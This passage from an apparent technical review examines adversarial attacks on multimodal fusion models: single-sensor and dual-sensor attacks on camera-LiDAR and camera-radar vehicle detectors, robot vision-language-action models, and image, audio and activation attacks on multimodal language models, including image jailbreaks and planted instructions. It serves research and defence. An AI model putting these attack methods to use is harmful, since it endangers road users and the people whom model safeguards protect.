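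This recovered most of the lost accuracy and had little effect on clean-data performance, where the score for cars fell from 93.5 to 90.6 and the scores on the other two tasks rose slightly. The odd-one-out network worked best where the channels shared the most information. On KITTI, where both depth maps describe the same scene, it identified the attacked channel at least 93.5% of the time. On EPIC-Kitchens, where sound and motion share less information, it identified attacked video frames 73.4% of the time.

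The check was not always responsible for the recovery. When Yang and colleagues replaced the odd-one-out network with random guesses, protection on EPIC-Kitchens disappeared. On CMU-MOSI, however, accuracy under an attack on the voice was 74.5% with random guesses, compared with 73.2% with the real network. For that attack, the gain over standard fusion probably came from training the fusion layers on altered inputs.

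The defence also assumes that the attacker can attack only one channel, and Yang and colleagues did not test joint attacks. The attacks they did test took ten steps, so a longer or better search might lower the figures. If there are only two channels, a disagreement between them would not by itself show which one is wrong.

### Why the experiments disagree

An attack on one channel destroyed nearly all of the accuracy in some of these experiments and almost none in others, partly because the models combined channels differently. Mozhegova and colleagues' late-fusion model has a trained final layer, which can learn to give the text more weight than the images. When they instead added the two classifiers' scores, the same image attack reduced the F1 score from 91.88 to 14.65, similar to the collapse Yang and colleagues saw when they averaged outputs.

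The attacker's choice of channel can matter even more. Li and colleagues ran a second test on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of videos showing 34 kinds of audible event. Their fused model was 86.5% accurate on clean videos, 85.6% under an attack on the sound, and 6.6% under an attack on the video. The model had learned to rely almost entirely on the video, so attacking the sound had little effect. Li and colleagues gave no audio-only figure for this dataset because audio alone performed poorly. Wang and colleagues saw something similar on KITTI, where the detector that joined raw inputs was extremely robust to LiDAR attacks, apparently because it made little use of LiDAR.

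The overlap in information between channels limits how much one can protect against an attack on another. Even with no attacker, the EPIC-Kitchens model could identify at most 21.9% of the actions without its video frames, down from about 30% with them. No method of combining the remaining channels can recover information they don't contain.

Results also depend on the size of the attack. When Mozhegova and colleagues joined image and text features before classification, the F1 score was 90.54 under an image attack of about 8 brightness steps, but 18.67 under one of 51 steps. Yu and colleagues attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene from colour and thermal pictures. It kept 53% of its clean score when they changed the colour picture by up to 10 brightness steps, and 29% at 40 steps. They describe the network as being as vulnerable as a single-sensor network, but did not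 report scores for one.

Another way to measure an attack's size is to count the values it changes. Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, removed small parts of the input that link an image to a text. In the worst case, removing 1.16% of the input made every attack succeed. They regard the fusion step as the weak point. However, covering the object a question asks about may also change the correct answer, so the model may not have been wrong in some of these cases.

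A defence looks much stronger if the attacker ignores it. Yang and colleagues tested an older defence that learns how much weight to give each channel. On EPIC-Kitchens, its action accuracy was 22.7% when they attacked the video frames using a separate single-channel model, but 6.2% when they built the attack against the defended system. With their own defence, accuracy fell from 24.5% to 16.8% between the same two attacks.

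The X-ray study has a related weakness. At the larger budget, a one-step attack on the images reduced the late-fusion model's F1 score to 79.05, but a ten-step attack reduced it only to 83.51. Extra steps normally make an attack stronger, so the ten-step search probably missed the best attack, and the model is likely less robust than either score suggests.

### Two channels that carry the same information

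Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, introduced the problem of single-source robustness with a simple linear model that shows why clean training leaves it to chance. Suppose the correct answer is

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

where only the camera measures z₁, only the LiDAR measures z₂, and both measure z₃. The model has to give z₃ a total weight of β₃, but it can divide that weight between the camera (g₁) and the LiDAR (g₂) in any way. Every division with g₁ + g₂ = β₃ gives perfect answers on clean data, so accuracy on clean data gives no reason to prefer one over another.

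The divisions differ greatly once a sensor is noisy or attacked. The table shows an example with β₁ = 1, β₂ = 3 and β₃ = 4. The noise columns give the average squared error when independent noise with variance 1 affects each reading from a sensor. The attack columns give the largest error an attacker can cause by shifting each reading from a sensor by up to 1.

| Weight on shared information (camera / LiDAR) | Noise: camera | Noise: LiDAR | Noise: both | Attack: camera | Attack: LiDAR | Attack: both |
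|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 4 | 1 | 25 | 26 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 / 2 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 / 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Training the model with noise in both sensors at once produces the even split, which has the lowest error in the "both" column. But a fault in the LiDAR alone then causes an error of 13. Kim and Ghosh propose minimising the worst error that noise in any one source can cause. This moves weight away from the LiDAR, which already matters more because of β₂, and reduces the worst single-source error to 10.

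In this example, the same division also best protects against an attacker who can reach only one sensor, whichever it is. It gives no extra protection against an attacker who can reach both, because the total damage is 8 however the model divides the shared weight.

Kim and Ghosh mainly study random noise. They compare ways of training a fused model, rather than comparing fused models with single-sensor ones. Their approach did not transfer well to deliberate attacks on KITTI. When Yang and colleagues adapted it by training on attacked inputs, the score for cars was between 4.0 and 9.4 under attack, and the score on clean inputs fell to 71.4.

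### When defending one channel weakens another

The linear example also suggests that defending only one sensor can leave the model more vulnerable to attacks on the other. The first row of the table is the best choice against attacks on the camera and the worst against attacks on the LiDAR, because it puts all the shared weight on the LiDAR.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in their street-scene detectors. After adversarial training against attacks on the whole camera image, the fused detectors became much more vulnerable to attacks on LiDAR. Training against LiDAR attacks usually made them more vulnerable to camera attacks, but by a smaller amount.

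A shift in reliance from one sensor to the other probably doesn't fully explain this. Training on camera attacks also lowered the clean score of the detector that joins raw inputs from 0.361 to 0.200, so it had much less accuracy left to lose. In most tests, this detector became less robust to the camera attacks it had trained on, whereas the same kind of training made the camera-only detector more robust to moderate attacks. Wang and colleagues think the fused detectors became too cautious, and they show an example of one drawing a far larger box around a car than necessary.

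Training on milder attacks hurt the clean score less. When Wang and colleagues limited LiDAR attacks to the boxes around cars, the clean score after training was 0.338, versus 0.301 when attacks could move every point in the scene. Training on both sensors at once also reduced side effects. The detector that joins raw inputs became somewhat more robust than the original to attacks on the whole image or the whole LiDAR scan, but the one that joins features remained less robust than the original to camera attacks.

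These results come from 2020 and from a fast training method that uses one-step attacks, so better training might avoid some of the damage. But the basic pattern also appeared in AVOD, a detector with a different design, where defending one sensor made that sensor slightly more robust and the other less robust.

A newer method tries to spread protection according to need. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, from November 2025, calls its method VARMAT. It estimates the vulnerability of each modality as the size of its features multiplied by the size of the loss gradient with respect to them. This is the first-order estimate of damage from earlier in the report, for an attacker whose budget is proportional to the size of the features. During training, VARMAT adds a penalty equal to the sum of the gradient sizes:

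penalty = β·Σ ‖∂L/∂xₘ‖

where xₘ stands for the features of modality m and β sets the strength of the penalty. Modalities with larger gradients contribute more, so training does most to reduce the sensitivity of the most exposed ones.

On CMU-MOSEI, a larger dataset of spoken opinions, a strong attack on the features reduced an undefended model's accuracy from 77.9% to zero. With ordinary one-step adversarial training, accuracy under the attack was 55.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 68.5%. The gains were larger on a humour dataset, but on handwritten digits paired with spoken ones, even the best model was only 11.1% accurate under the same attack.

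The study also tested training with attacks on only the most vulnerable modality, video. With three of the four training methods, this produced a less robust model than training with attacks on all modalities. In the case above, accuracy was 51.9% instead of 55.8%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that concentrating a defence on one channel can weaken the whole system.

VARMAT's figures need some caution because the attacks change encoder features, while real attackers usually control only the raw input. The model that kept 68.5% accuracy under feature attacks kept only 9.6% when the researchers attacked the inputs instead, at a smaller relative budget. Models that combined VARMAT with the other three training methods kept between 39% and 54%. The study does not include single-modality models, so it shows how to train a fused model better, but not whether fusion was a good idea.

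### Dependence on a channel that disappears

A model's dependence on a second modality is visible when that modality is missing, even without an attack. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on text and images, then tested them on text alone by replacing every image with a blank input. They compared each classifier with a matching model trained only on text for the same task.

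One study tested nine model designs on three datasets: hateful memes, chest X-rays with reports, and pictures paired with sentences, labeled by whether the picture supports the sentence. In all 27 combinations, the model trained on both modalities did worse on text alone than the text-only model. The difference averaged 3.3 points of F1, but it was less than one point in 11 combinations, and some of those differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

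The largest difference came from a network whose text and image parts exchange information through attention layers. On the picture-and-sentence task, it scored 86.6 with both inputs and 66.4 with text alone. The text-only model scored 81.9, so only about 5 points of the 20-point drop came from losing the image, and the rest came from how the fused model had learned to use the text.

Sui and colleagues looked for traces of this dependence in the networks' weights. For the layers where text and image information meet, they measured the angle between the main input directions those layers had learned to use and the ones the same layers had learned in the text-only models. Larger angles went with larger drops in performance, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 27 combinations. This does not prove that the change in direction causes the drop, but rotating one layer of the attention-based model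 part of the way back towards its text-only counterpart recovered 8.1 points on text alone and lowered performance by only 0.1 points when both inputs were present.

An attacker who can make only small changes to an image cannot blank it out, so these scores do not measure robust error. But they show that a clean channel may be less useful inside a fused model than on its own, which limits how well it can compensate for an attacked one. Training can largely correct this. When Sui and colleagues retrained the attention-based model on a mix of examples with and without images, it recovered 13.6 points on text alone, almost closing the gap with the text-only model, and lost 0.9 points with both inputs.

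## What does this mean for vehicles and robots?

In tests on driving data, adding LiDAR to a camera has usually made a detector harder to fool through the camera. Adding LiDAR helps much less against an object shaped to deceive both sensors at once. Adding a camera to a LiDAR-only detector can also expose it to attacks through the images that would not have affected it before.

### What a physical attacker can change

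Most of the attacks described so far change numbers in a stored image or recording. Someone at the roadside rarely has that access and must instead alter the scene or the signal, for example with a printed pattern, an oddly shaped object or a laser. This changes what counts as a small attack. A sticker may completely change the pixels it covers but cover only a small part of the image, and it has to keep working as the car approaches from different distances and angles. For a solid object, the natural limit is how far the attacker may move each point of its surface.

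Each sensor has its own weaknesses. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on self-driving vehicles. Cameras capture fine detail but work poorly in the dark, and printed patterns can mislead them. An attacker with a laser can add false points to a LiDAR scan. Radar works in fog and rain but has a coarser resolution. Attacks also differ in cost. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) points out that LiDAR attacks need laser equipment or an industrial 3D printer, while a camera attack needs only a printed patch.

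An attacker who wants to deceive a camera and a LiDAR together can either use a separate device for each and synchronise them, or make one physical change that both sensors register. Earlier calculations gave each channel its own budget, as if the attacker could choose the two changes independently. But a dent in a single object shifts both the LiDAR points and the pixels, so the attacker has fewer combinations to choose from than two separate budgets would allow.

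Fusion also creates a vulnerability that neither sensor has alone. A fused detector must pair each camera image with a LiDAR scan from the same moment, and *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies attacks on that pairing. If an attacker delays one stream by half a second, a car crossing the road at 30 km/h appears in two places about four metres apart, even though both sensors are working correctly.

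### Backup or weak link

The rule for combining two sensors' outputs determines which mistakes become rarer. As a made-up example, suppose that under some attack each sensor misses 10% of real obstacles and reports a phantom obstacle in 10% of empty scenes.

| Rule | Obstacles missed | Phantoms reported |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 10% |
| Report if either sensor detects something, independent errors | 1% | 19% |
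| Report only if both sensors detect something, independent errors | 19% | 1% |
| Either rule, if both sensors always err together | 10% | 10% |

Missing a real obstacle and detecting a phantom one are both dangerous on a road, since a phantom can make a car brake suddenly in traffic. A second sensor reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other if the sensors' errors are independent, but it has no effect on either if the errors always coincide.

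Some detectors apply the stricter rule implicitly. A cascaded design first uses the camera image to propose regions that may hold a car, then examines only the LiDAR points in those regions, so it cannot detect a car that the camera misses. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021) tested this design and one that fuses image and LiDAR features against an object with an optimised shape and texture, placed on top of a car. Both designs were vulnerable when the object altered the image. When it altered only the LiDAR points, the attack worked much better on the cascaded design, probably because the fused one could still use image features.

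### Attacks on the camera alone

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, attacked the image inputs of five camera-only detectors and two camera–LiDAR detectors. All seven locate objects such as cars and pedestrians in nuScenes, a dataset of real street scenes recorded with six cameras and LiDAR. The table gives mean average precision, from 0 to 100, for three of the camera-only detectors and both camera–LiDAR detectors. The adversarial patches cover 10% of each object's area in the image, and the LiDAR data are unaltered.

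| Detector | Inputs | No attack | New patch for every object and frame | One patch per category of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDepth | Camera | 33.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| DETR3D | Camera | 34.7 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 37.0 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| TransFusion | Camera and LiDAR | 67.2 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| BEVFusion | Camera and LiDAR | 68.5 | 29.1 | 61.4 |

Under the per-frame patches, TransFusion lost 31% of its score and BEVFusion 58%, while the three camera-only detectors lost 93% to 95%. BEVFusion lost more points than the camera-only detectors, but it started from a much higher score and still ended far ahead. A physical attacker can't print a new patch for every video frame, so the last column is closer to a real attack, and both fused detectors lost much less there. Faint noise over the whole image gave a similar ranking. A one-step attack that changed pixels by up to eight brightness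 levels lowered nuScenes' combined detection score by 10.0 points for BEVFusion and 30.6 for BEVFormer.

Zhu and colleagues did not test a LiDAR-only detector, but one would keep its clean score because it does not use the images. Cheng and colleagues note that LiDAR-only detectors are significantly more accurate than camera-only ones, and the five camera-only detectors scored 29.2 to 37.0 on clean images. A good LiDAR-only detector would have beaten BEVFusion's 29.1 under the per-frame patches. BEVFusion is much more robust to this attack than a camera-only detector but less robust than a LiDAR-only one, so whether fusion widened the attack surface depends on which sensor the vehicle had first.

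Cheng and colleagues also attacked only the camera, and tested the attack on six camera-LiDAR detectors and the camera-only BEVFormer. They optimised a patch for each detector and attached it to a target object, such as a car or pedestrian. The fused detectors' average confidence in the target fell by 79%, from 0.728 to 0.156, while BEVFormer's fell by 90%, from 0.955 to 0.095. On average, LiDAR helped only slightly, even though its data were clean and it is normally the more informative sensor for this task. TransFusion, which held up best in Zhu and colleagues' tests, lost 89% of its confidence here, but those tests measured accuracy over a whole dataset rather than confidence in a single target.

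A patch on the road produced a worse result for fusion. Two of the six fused detectors, both versions of BEVFusion, were sensitive to changes anywhere in the picture, so a patch on the ground could hide people and vehicles near it. Mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353 for one version and from 0.886 to 0.553 for the other. The other four fused detectors and the camera-only BEVFormer hardly changed. BEVFormer scored 0.514 under attack, so the first version of BEVFusion started far ahead of it and ended well behind. The cause must lie in how BEVFusion processes images rather than in fusion itself, because the other four fused detectors resisted the same kind of attack.

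Cheng and colleagues then photographed people next to a printed patch and inserted the photographs into 30 frames of driving data with matching LiDAR scans. The average detection confidence for the pedestrians dropped from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the patch still works after being printed and photographed, but the experiment did not include a vehicle driving past it.

### When the second sensor is radar

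Radar has protected cameras much less than LiDAR has. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar. Two detect objects and three estimate the distance to each point in the scene. The camera attacks blurred or distorted the image, which an attacker might do by placing a lens in front of the camera or using sound to disturb its image stabiliser. The radar attacks removed points, added false ones or altered the measured distances.

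Strong vertical blur lowered the mean average precision of CRN, the better of the two object detectors, from 0.473 to 0.354. It also made the average distance error of the other three models two to five times as large. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's precision only from 0.575 to 0.559 (the radar tests had a different clean score) and raised the other models' distance errors by 2% to 4%.

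Under the strongest versions of most camera attacks, CRN scored about 0.35 and the other detector about 0.27, whatever the type of blur. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, and a nuScenes car has six cameras. The scores may therefore have levelled off because the front camera had stopped contributing while the other five still worked. If so, the damage to detection directly ahead of the car would be larger than the overall scores show.

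The models resist radar attacks because they make little use of radar. Typically, the model proposes object locations from camera images, then discards radar points that match none of them. This removes many false points, but it also means the model can't use radar to detect an obstacle that the camera missed. LiDAR has a larger role in the fused detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested. Under a type of blur that cut BEVFormer's score from 37.0 to 2.7, TransFusion's fell only from 67.2 to 65.5.

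Zhou and colleagues included no camera-only or radar-only models, so their results cannot show whether adding radar made the camera systems more or less robust. They also did not optimise the attacks against the models, and an attacker who did could cause more damage through either sensor.

A full comparison needs to test fused, camera-only and LiDAR-only detectors under the same attacks. The street-scene experiment by Wang and colleagues did this, and fused detectors were more robust in most cases when the attack covered one sensor. Joining the inputs early was more robust than joining them late, but the difference largely disappeared after adversarial training. *Unity is Strength?* (2024) provides a larger benchmark of this kind, with seven fused and five single-sensor detectors, five LiDAR attacks and six camera attacks modelled on physical interference. Its code is public, so engineers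 can test newer detectors against the same attacks.

### One object that deceives both sensors

The usual argument for fusion is that an attacker cannot corrupt every sensor at once, so some rule for combining them can always rely on a clean one. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested this assumption with a single object. Paint hardly affects LiDAR, but changing an object's shape affects both the LiDAR points and the camera image. So they took a computer model of a traffic cone, bench or toy car and adjusted its surface by up to 2 cm in each direction until neither sensor's detector recognised it.

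The researchers inserted each object into 100 real driving scenes, seven metres ahead of the car, which is about the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. The detectors came from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. An attack succeeded only if both the camera and LiDAR detectors missed the object, because no rule for combining their outputs can then recover it. The success rate was 100% for the cone and the bench and 91% to 97% for the toy car. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the attack worked because of the specific shape chosen, not because the surface was rough.

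A system that reports an obstacle if either sensor sees one cannot miss more objects than its camera alone would, because it misses an object only when the camera misses it too. Cao and colleagues' result is consistent with this, but it shows that the second sensor can add almost no protection against an attacker who designs for both, as in the last row of the table of invented figures.

Having many chances to detect the cone as the car approached did not help either. In a driving simulator, an Apollo-controlled car approached the altered cone at 30 km/h and hit it in all 100 runs, because both detectors missed it in every frame. The car stopped for the ordinary cone every time. Extra looks, like the second sensor, protect the car only if their errors are at least partly independent. If each look had an independent 50% chance of missing the cone, ten looks would all miss it about once in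 a thousand approaches.

There is less evidence from physical tests. With a LiDAR on a real vehicle, the detector found an altered cube 75 cm wide in 1 of 108 scans and an ordinary box in 84 of 99. To test both sensors together, Cao and colleagues printed a cone at less than a sixth of full size and placed it on a miniature road. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions, but missed an ordinary cone at one. No real car drove towards a full-size cone, and the attacker knew the detectors in detail. However, objects designed for one pair of detectors also deceived other pairs about 75% of the time.

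Apollo and Autoware combine camera and LiDAR detections by fixed rules, and Cao and colleagues left networks with learned fusion for later work. *AdvMTO* (2026) tested two such networks, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, on an object with altered colours and shape, which each network received through the camera, the LiDAR or both. BEVFusion was harmed more by the altered LiDAR input, and DeepInteraction by the altered camera input. Altering both inputs harmed each network the most. An engineer therefore has to test the particular network to find out which sensor needs the most protection, because the list of sensors isn't enough to tell.

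The opposite attack makes both sensors detect something that does not exist. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added a false object to the camera image and a matching cluster of LiDAR points at the same place, which deceived a fused detector in 85.5% of 400 street scenes. They simulated an infrared projector and a LiDAR signal injector by editing the sensor data and built neither device, so the experiment does not show whether an attacker could keep both aligned on a moving car.

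### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) survey more than 500 papers relevant to the safety of these robots and other machines that act in the physical world. They argue that every added capability brings new vulnerabilities. A face-recognition lock can be attacked only through its sensor, a talking museum guide also through language, and a robot arm also through its plans and movements. These examples show a wider attack surface in the weak sense of more entry points. They do not establish that the arm fails more often than a simpler machine would at the same task.

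Many of these systems use the same ready-made image encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP. Li and colleagues warn that a weakness in the encoder passes to every model that relies on it. Two robots from different makers may therefore fail on the same altered object. Two cameras on one robot may also both fail if their images go through the same encoder.

Errors also accumulate over a task. If a task takes ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. An attack that lowers each step's success rate to 90% lowers the task's to about 35%. Real robots can do better if they detect a failed grasp and try again, or worse if one wrong movement puts them in a position that never occurred in training. A detector's accuracy on single pictures therefore poorly predicts how often a robot under attack will finish its task.

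Robot arms often have other sensors that could help, though each covers only some attacks. A wrist camera sees the workspace from another angle, so a sticker at the edge of the table may affect only the main camera, but a pattern on the object itself appears in both. Depth sensors measure shape and are unaffected by printed colours. Touch sensors can detect that the gripper is empty, but only after the arm has moved. Joint sensors are hard for an outsider to reach because they are inside the robot, but they measure the position of the arm, not of the object it is reaching for. None of these sensors can supply the correct instruction. If an attacker changes "put the knife in the drawer" to "hand me the knife", the robot may do the wrong thing even if every camera captures the scene correctly.

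The driving experiments do not show how much these sensors reduce the harm to a robot arm. The direct test would be to train one vision-language-action model with and without the extra sensor, attack both versions the same way, and compare how many tasks each completes. Li and colleagues list the fragility of multimodal fusion among the challenges the field has overlooked.

### What defences have achieved

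Defences that work on each sensor separately have given partial protection. Cao and colleagues tried several ways of simplifying the inputs before detection, and median smoothing, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, worked best against the altered cone. It lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without affecting the detection of ordinary cones. Retraining one camera detector on altered benches lowered the rate to 69%. Adversarial training with a short two-step attack lowered it only to 95%, perhaps because two steps are too few to find damaging shapes. The attacker did not adapt to the smoothing, and similar methods have failed against attackers who did.

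Consistency checks compare sensor readings, so they should work well against an attack on one sensor, such as a patch that hides a pedestrian from the camera but not from LiDAR. They cannot detect the altered cone, which both sensors miss, or the coordinated phantom, which both sensors detect as a real object. Khan, Islam and Hasan also describe attacks that keep false LiDAR data consistent with the camera image, which makes the attacks harder to detect.

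A check that detects a disagreement between two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, so the car must still choose how to respond. Slowing down is often the safest response, but an attacker can then stop traffic by deliberately causing disagreements. Published evidence on such checks is scarce. Khan, Islam and Hasan found no defences that account for consistency between sensors, and Zhou and colleagues recommend the checks for camera–radar systems but did not test them.

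Another defence is to fall back on fewer sensors. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) proposes a minimum standard, which is that if one sensor fails, the fused system should do no worse than a system that uses only the other. The fusion methods it examined did not meet this standard, and the 2023 version reports that they inevitably fail when the LiDAR malfunctions. If a fused network cannot meet the standard, the researchers recommend combining the results of two separate networks. In *UniBEV*, Wang, Caesar and colleagues designed a detector that can use both sensors or either one without retraining.

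These studies deal with broken or missing sensors, which are easier to handle than attacked ones. The system can detect a disconnected LiDAR because the data stop, but an attacked LiDAR keeps sending data that look normal, so the system must detect the attack before it can stop relying on that sensor. The remaining sensor may also be vulnerable. According to *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), recent LiDAR-only detectors are more accurate than their predecessors but just as vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

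Limits on a robot's actions work even when every sensor is wrong. If a delivery robot's motor cannot exceed walking speed, no pattern or false instruction can make it go faster. Halving a vehicle's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Such limits reduce the harm from a mistake but not the number of mistakes, and they reduce performance all the time, not only under attack. They are also harder to apply to cars, which have to drive fast on motorways and can cause a crash by stopping. Automatic emergency braking, which may use its own radar or ultrasonic sensors, is a partial substitute, but Cao and colleagues cite a test in which the systems in popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time.

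### Choosing the next sensor

A new sensor is most useful when it fails independently of the existing sensors, is hard for an attacker to reach, and can be discounted by the system when it is wrong. Few sensors meet all three conditions. A second camera beside the first extends the view and provides a backup if a lens breaks, but a printed patch will probably deceive both. LiDAR is largely unaffected by paint that fools a camera, but an object's shape can fool both. Radar may add independence, but shape affects its signal too, and a model that keeps only the radar points matching camera-based detections loses most of the benefit.

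A designer can test the third condition before the vehicle goes on the road by attacking the new sensor as strongly as the threat model allows and comparing the new system with the old one, which never had the sensor. If the new system does worse, it has not learned to ignore bad data from that sensor, and the vehicle was safer against that attacker without the sensor. The designer should then repeat the test with an object that all the sensors can register, because attacking each sensor separately would not have revealed the problem with Apollo's cone.

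## Are images and audio easier to attack than text in multimodal language models?

Images and audio are easier to attack than text when the attacker makes small, hidden changes, because far more such changes are possible in an image or a recording than in a sentence, and the attacker can use gradients to choose them. But planted instructions that a person could read or hear usually work better as text, because most current models are less likely to follow the same instruction in an image or a recording.

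### Why pixels and sound might be weaker

An attacker can brighten a pixel by a single step, but text reaches a language model as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens, which a reader may notice. Finding a good swap is also slow, because a thorough search tries every token in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, at each position. For an image, one gradient calculation gives the direction in which to change every pixel.

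Images also give the attacker more choices per token. Choosing one text token out of 50,000 provides log₂(50,000), or about 15.6 bits. *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that turns a 448 by 448 colour picture into 256 tokens, an average of 2,352 pixel values per token. If an attacker can change each value by at most 16/255, each has about 33 possible levels, or 5 bits, which makes almost 12,000 bits per token.

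The figures for sound are similar. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 samples per second, at 16 bits each. At the 25 tokens per second that EmbeddingGemma 2 uses, each audio token covers 640 samples, or 10,240 bits. An attacker who has to keep the changes quiet can use only some of those bits.

The basic audio result dates from 2018, when Carlini and Wagner made small changes to recordings so that a speech recogniser transcribed phrases of their choice. There is still little research on audio. Of the 65 attack and vulnerability studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

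### Fort's scaling law

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) turns the argument about bits into a testable hypothesis that models are vulnerable because attackers control many more input dimensions than they need to determine the output. An image classifier takes 150,528 numbers and chooses among perhaps 1,000 classes, so any picture can lie close to a region of almost any class.

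Fort tested this on language models because both sides of the comparison are easy to vary. The attacker changes the activations of the first *a* tokens in a prompt, which are the lists of numbers that represent those tokens inside the model. The goal is to make the model output an exact sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence that the attacker can force half of the time turned out to be proportional to *a*:

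t_max = κa

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that one token's activations can control. Fort predicts it by counting bits. One token's activations are *d* numbers of *p* bits each, or *dp* bits. Choosing κ tokens from a vocabulary of size V takes κ·log₂V bits. If the attacker needs χ bits of input to fix one bit of output, then

κ = dp / (χ·log₂V)

With d = 512, p = 16, V = 50,000 and χ = 20, one token's activations hold 8,192 bits and κ is about 26. (Fort's paper mistakenly gives 2,048 bits.) The table shows the measured values. Pythia, Phi and TinyStories are families of small open language models.

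| Model | Parameters | Dimension d | Multiplier κ | Resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

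Fort emphasises that χ stays between 15 and 25 within the Pythia family while the number of parameters grows fortyfold. In the other three models, χ ranges from 27 to 49, so it is not a universal constant. Phi-1 and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model have the same number of dimensions, but the attacker controls three times as much output in Pythia.

The law also held when Fort let the attacker change only a fraction *f* of the numbers, or required one change to work on *n* prompts at once. The limit then becomes κfa/n. The attack's distance from the output mattered surprisingly little. In the smallest Pythia model, κ did not visibly fall until about 100 tokens separated the two, and it was still about 8 after 2,000 tokens.

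Fort then attacked the same small model through its text. Forcing one output token required swapping about eight input tokens, so changing a token's activations was about 200 times as powerful as swapping the token itself. But the text attack needed fewer bits, about 8 for each bit of output, compared with 22 for activations. Activations were the stronger target only because they contain many more bits.

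Fort's experiments omit a limit on the size of the change and an image encoder, both of which matter for images. They therefore do not measure robust error at a budget, and they attack the activations directly. The law also concerns long, exact outputs, while many attackers want much less, such as turning a "yes" into a "no", which is one bit. If the law extends to such short outputs, one text token contains enough bits, so an image's extra capacity gives no advantage by this count.

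### Pixels do not give free control of activations

An image attacker changes pixels, which the encoder converts into the image tokens that the language model receives. In Qwen2.5-VL, the 256 image tokens have 3,584 numbers each and together hold about 14.7 million bits. An attacker with a pixel budget of 16/255 controls only about 3 million bits, and so cannot produce most activation patterns.

Arokiaraj and colleagues tested how much control remains when an attacker can change only the pixels. With full access to the model, they altered 200 photographs to make it answer with the caption "A coconut." Fort's formula with χ = 20 predicts that someone who controlled all the image activations directly could dictate more than 40,000 tokens, but the pixel attack often failed to produce three tokens. It both reached its target inside the model and made the word "coconut" appear in the model's own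 caption for only 38 of the 200 photographs.

Arokiaraj and colleagues also tracked the rank of the word "coconut" among all 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary as the input passed through the model. Where the image features enter the language model, the attack moved the word up by an average of 5,724 places for the 38 susceptible photographs and 3,619 places for a sample of the resistant ones. By the last layer, the word was still 3,754 places higher than normal for the susceptible photographs, but 1,580 places lower for the resistant ones. They conclude that an attack's success depends more on the language model than on the encoder.

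The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The study classed photographs as resistant if an attack on the encoder alone had worked poorly on them, so the two groups already differed at the encoder. It also tested only one model with one target caption, and did not intervene in the layers to establish cause and effect.

A longer attack can overcome this resistance, at least in another model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), 10,000-step attacks made LLaVA produce a chosen caption almost every time, with budgets of only 4/255 and 8/255. The coconut attack used 500 steps in each of its two stages. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, and Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP scores a huge variety of noise-like inputs as strong matches for a caption. An encoder therefore makes precise control harder, but an ordinary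 one gives little protection against a determined white-box attacker.

### Do image attacks transfer between models?

The companies behind most leading models do not release their parameters, so an outside attacker has to optimise an image against open models and hope it also works on the closed one. In 2024, this seemed unlikely to work. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) and found that images optimised to get past one model's safeguards had little or no effect on others unless the models were very similar.

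Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* by separating attacks on the data that models share from attacks on a model's internal representation. Suppose a network computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. A second network rotates the representation and the weights in the same way, so it gives exactly the same answers. Any change to x then affects both networks equally.

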